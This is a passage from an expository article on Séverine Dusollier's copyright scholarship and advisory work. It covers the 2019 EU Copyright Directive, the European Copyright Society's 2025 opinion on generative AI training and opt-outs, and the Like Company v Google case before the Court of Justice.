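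The right would also need a defendant with a clear duty. Ordering a publisher to remove a lock or stop making a false copyright claim is fairly easy, but requiring the owner of the only copy of a manuscript to let people in to read it is much harder. Dusollier had distinguished free use from free access in the WIPO study, but she also wanted the law to guarantee access to public domain material without discrimination. An inclusive right limited to free use would be easier to enforce, but it would not help readers if the manuscript's owner refused them access.

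Dusollier has since worked with artists on reuse and authorship. PARSE Journal lists her as an author of "Conversation Transcripts", with Jennifer Hayashida, Femke Snelting and Eva Weinmayr, and of "Reuse Prompts", which she signed with seventeen others. She had thanked one of them, Nicolas Malevé, in her 2006 article on Creative Commons. The journal lists her current interests as digital copyright, the concept of authorship, and contracts that protect authors and performers, a subject close to her earlier complaint about the Belgian theatre.

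## What has she advised on European copyright reform and generative AI?

Dusollier has also advised the institutions that make copyright law. In Belgium she has sat on the Council of Intellectual Property, which advises the government. The University of Namur lists her as chair of a European Commission committee on 5 March 2014 but doesn't name the committee. The single date suggests a one-off meeting rather than a standing post. For the European Parliament she researched creators' contracts and wrote a report on consumers.

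### Consumers and copyright

The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee requested the consumer report, *The relations between copyright law and consumers' rights from a European perspective* (2010). Dusollier finished it that November, the same month she presented her public domain study in Geneva, and signed it as director of CRID.

Copyright traditionally had little to do with consumers. Someone who bought a CD had a contract with the shop, while copyright governed the companies that made and sold the disc. Dusollier explained that digital technology had changed this in two ways. The rule on temporary copies that she had criticised in her thesis brought ordinary reading and listening under the reproduction right, which covers copying. Companies had also begun to supply online content under licences that restrict what buyers may do with it.

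As in her thesis, she wanted copyright exceptions that contracts could not override, including one for private copying, which consumers had come to expect. She also recommended requiring all EU member states to adopt the same exceptions. She thought people should be able to resell a download as long as they handed over the file and deleted their own copy.

On levies, she argued that copying a purchased song to another device causes rightholders little or no harm, so they might need no compensation for it. She also opposed making users prove that every copy they rely on came from a lawful source, which most consumers could not do. Some countries had introduced this condition to fight file-sharing.

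### Her verdict on the 2019 Directive

Dusollier assessed the whole directive in *The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market*, a 52-page article published in August 2020. Her verdict, given in the subtitle, was "some progress, a few bad choices, and an overall failed ambition".

The most promising provisions, in her view, were those on contracts. Authors and performers usually have less bargaining power than the companies that publish or produce their work. Articles 18 to 22 give them several protections:

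- appropriate and proportionate pay when they license or transfer their rights (Article 18);
- regular information about how companies use their work and what it earns (Article 19);
- extra pay if the original fee turns out to be disproportionately low (Article 20);
- a voluntary procedure for settling disputes about information and extra pay out of court (Article 21);
- the power to take back their rights if nobody exploits the work (Article 22).

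For example, a novelist who sold the film rights to a book for a small sum could ask for more if the film became a hit.

Dusollier named two other provisions as the most contentious. Article 15 gives press publishers a right over the online use of their publications, in an attempt to make Google News and similar services pay. Article 17 requires video-sharing platforms such as YouTube to get licences for copyrighted material their users upload, or to filter it when rightholders ask. These are presumably among the bad choices, although she called them only "contentious".

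Earlier directives had mainly brought national laws closer together and strengthened the rights of the creative industries. Dusollier argued that with this one, the European Union had the broader ambition of regulating the whole market for creative works and making it fair. She found the result incomplete and inconsistent. Her subtitle called the ambition failed, but her abstract left open whether the measures would work. In 2020 it was too early to know, since member states had until June 2021 to transpose them into national law.

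### The European Copyright Society

How well the contract rules worked would depend on how each state turned phrases like "appropriate and proportionate" into law. In 2020 the European Copyright Society, a group of academics Dusollier co-founded in 2012, published a comment on how to implement Articles 18 to 22. The research catalogue of Luiss, a university in Rome, lists Dusollier first among the comment's nineteen authors. She had also signed the Society's opinion on music sampling, written for a German case before the Court of Justice.

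The Society takes no money or instructions from companies or other interested parties. Its members teach in various European countries. Its opinions represent the views of a majority of members, so an individual member may disagree with a text the Society publishes.

Dusollier drafted the European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (January 2025) with fellow members Martin Kretschmer, Thomas Margoni, Péter Mezei, João Pedro Quintais and Ole-Andreas Rognstad. Seventeen members signed it, including Alain Strowel, who had sat on her thesis jury. Alexander Peukert took no position because he was chairing a group working on the copyright part of the EU's code of practice for AI. A law journal published the text in March as Dusollier, Kretschmer and colleagues (2025). It is the main statement on generative AI to carry her name, but nobody outside the drafting committee can tell which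 passages she wrote.

### What happens to an opted-out news article

Generative AI models learn to produce text, images or music from huge collections of existing material. Developers usually copy that material first, and in Europe they often rely on the copyright exceptions for text and data mining. This is the automated analysis of digital text and data to find information such as patterns and trends. The 2019 Directive contains two of these exceptions, which Margoni and Kretschmer (2021) distinguished by who may use them. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, unless the rightholder has opted out.

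Suppose a newspaper publishes an article on its website with a valid opt-out, for example through robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site automated programs should not access. An AI company's crawler, a program that collects web pages, copies the article anyway. The Society considered that copying a work for mining is in most cases a reproduction, which requires permission or an exception. Because of the opt-out, the company can't rely on Article 4 and needs a licence. A university that copied the same article for scientific research could rely on Article 3, to which the opt-out does not apply.

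The answer is less certain if the newspaper opts out after the crawler's visit, or if the crawler finds the article on another website with no opt-out. The Society asked EU institutions to settle both points. It also wanted them to examine whether widespread opt-outs would leave researchers with fewer sources they could lawfully access.

The company then trains its model, which adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers as it learns to predict text. The Society argued that the mining exceptions can apply to training. The directive defines mining to include "any automated analytical technique", and the EU's AI Act of 2024 is based on the assumption that the exceptions apply to general-purpose models. But the exceptions may not cover every step of training. This reading helps the newspaper that opted its article out, because the opt-out then covers training too. If the model has memorised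 parts of the article, it is uncertain whether the model itself contains a copy.

Finally, a chatbot built on the model answers a reader's question. Neither mining exception covers this stage, even for articles without an opt-out, because the exceptions permit only the copying needed for mining. An answer that states the facts in new words can still be lawful, because it may use nothing that copyright protects. Repeating several paragraphs probably requires permission or another exception. The Society found considerable uncertainty about answers that reproduce training material and called for more research.

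Separating these stages also affects how the three-step test, the international limit on copyright exceptions, applies. A newspaper may lose readers because a chatbot answers their questions, but the Society attributed that loss to the chatbot's output and did not count it against the exception for training. Lost income from selling articles as training data might count. The Society presented this as an interpretation of the law and did not say whether it thought the law was desirable.

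The analysis depends on a broad reproduction right, which includes even brief technical copies. In a footnote, the Society acknowledged that several scholars, including some of the signatories, dispute this rule. Dusollier is probably one of them, given her earlier criticism of it. But if technical copies did not count, AI companies might need no exception to train on the article, and the newspaper's opt-out would have much less effect. A narrower right would protect readers, but it would also weaken the position of authors who want to be paid for training.

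### Opt-outs, transparency and research datasets

The AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs. The Society wanted companies to publish these policies, keep them up to date and follow them. It opposed making any single opt-out technology compulsory, since a better one might emerge. It also asked who may opt out, because publishers and the societies that manage authors' rights had begun to reserve rights through announcements resembling press releases, which crawlers are unlikely to read.

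Companies must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Society wanted these summaries to explain how and when companies had respected opt-outs, and what sort of access they had to the material. The Commission's July 2025 template is less detailed. Large companies must list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped. A newspaper might learn from the list that a company scraped its website, but not whether the company took a particular article.

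The Society was also concerned about enforcement. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the AI Act does not let authors claim damages. The Society suggested looking at competition law, where a finding against a company can lead to private claims. It also noted that the rules do not cover organisations that collect training data without supplying a model.

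One of these is LAION, a German non-profit that published a large dataset of links to images. A photographer sued it for copying a picture while preparing the dataset. In September 2024 the Hamburg district court rejected the claim and accepted that LAION had made the copy for scientific research. The Society feared that AI companies could use such datasets to get around opt-outs. It pointed out that LAION's dataset contained only links, so a company that wanted to train on the images still had to copy them itself, and would need to rely on Article 4 or, if the rightholder had opted out, get a licence.

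This reasoning works well for lists of links, but it is less helpful when a research body passes on copies of the works, or a finished model that a company then sells. The Society left that question open. Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed the photographer's appeal in December 2025.

### Who gets paid

By early 2025, publishers and image libraries were selling AI companies access to their collections. A journalist whose newspaper article is included may get nothing from the sale. The Society argued that Article 18 entitles authors and performers to an appropriate and proportionate share, including when a publisher first opts out and then sells permission.

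With so many works in a dataset, each share could be tiny or impossible to calculate. The Society therefore proposed investigating other forms of payment. Authors could keep a right to payment even after transferring their copyright, or be paid through collective schemes. Money could also go to cultural funds or to the creative sectors that AI affects.

The Society went further and claimed that Article 18 requires payment at every relevant stage, from training to the commercial use of similar output. This claim is harder to defend because Article 18 applies when authors license or transfer their rights. If a publisher never opts out, an AI company can mine its articles under Article 4 without a licence, so the publisher receives no fee to share with the journalist. Paying the journalist in that case would probably take new legislation. The Society partly recognised this by asking the Commission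 to consider remuneration rights.

### The case for requiring permission

Nicola Lucchi, a law professor in Barcelona, gave the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee very different advice in July 2025. In *Generative AI and Copyright*, Lucchi (2025) argued that the mining exception was not designed for models that learn from creative expression to produce more of it, and that using the exception for training therefore distorts its purpose. Lucchi also considered opt-outs impractical because they have no common technical standard and no tag can reliably track every copy of a work.

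Lucchi proposed exploring a system in which developers need permission by default, supported by a public registry and a payment scheme set up by law. The newspaper would then not have to opt out.

The Society agreed with Lucchi that the legislature could not have fully foreseen generative AI in 2019 and that authors should be paid. But it relied on the wording of the exceptions and on the AI Act, while Lucchi relied on the purpose of the exceptions. The Society has the better argument about existing law, because by 2024 legislators knew about generative AI and still told model providers to respect Article 4 opt-outs. Lucchi's objections are more persuasive as reasons to change the law.

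Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) took the opposite position in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, arguing that training a language model is not in itself reproduction. Their argument is close to the doubt the Society expressed in its footnote.

The European Parliament moved towards Lucchi's position in its resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), adopted on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. It called current copyright law insufficient for licensing works to AI companies and asked for additional rules. It wanted the EU's intellectual property office to manage a list of opt-outs. It also wanted courts to presume that a company had used a rightholder's work if the company was not transparent enough about its data, unless the company could prove otherwise.

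Members also wanted EU copyright law to apply to any model sold in Europe, wherever it was trained. The Society had been wary of this idea. A recital of the AI Act already suggests it, but the Society thought the recital arguably went beyond the article it was meant to explain, and conflicted with the principle that copyright law applies only within its own territory.

The resolution is not binding. The European Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that it was preparing a review of the 2019 Directive, including the mining exceptions, and finishing a study on a registry that would recognise works by their digital fingerprints. Such a registry could help with the copy of the news article on another website, because the opt-out would apply to the text wherever it appeared. According to CEPA, a think tank, Commission Executive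 Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has maintained that the mining exception covers AI training.

### Like Company v Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice involves Article 15, one of the two provisions that Dusollier had called most contentious. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news and other websites, sued Google, alleging that it had used the company's articles to train the models behind its Gemini chatbot and had reproduced them in answers to users. In April 2025 a Budapest court asked the Court of Justice about both uses.

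The European Copyright Society urged the judges to be cautious. It criticised the Hungarian court for confusing chatbots, language models and search engines, and for mixing up the rights of press publishers with those of authors. It warned that a rash decision could lead to a licensing economy dominated by non-European multinationals, without giving creators control or a fair share of the money. A journal published the text in May 2026 as *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*. Its first-named authors are Mezei, Kretschmer, Margoni and Peukert, so it is less closely tied to Dusollier than the 2025 opinion.

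On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court, recommended that the judges leave the training questions unanswered (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He found nothing to show that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and he did not consider training an "online use" of a press publication, the use Article 15 covers. He discussed training anyway, warning that some of his views were provisional. Like the Society, he thought that training involves reproduction and that the mining exception generally permits it.

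His advice on chatbot answers concerned systems that look up web pages while responding to a user. Publishers have a right over how they present the facts in their articles, but no monopoly on the facts themselves. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), a chatbot could infringe that right by getting past a paywall to reach an article, or by following the article's presentation so closely that users no longer need to open the original.

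The company behind the chatbot would be responsible if such use was part of its business model or it had not taken adequate steps to prevent it, according to *Чатботи зі штучним інтелектом можуть порушувати права видавців преси* (2026) in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес. Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.
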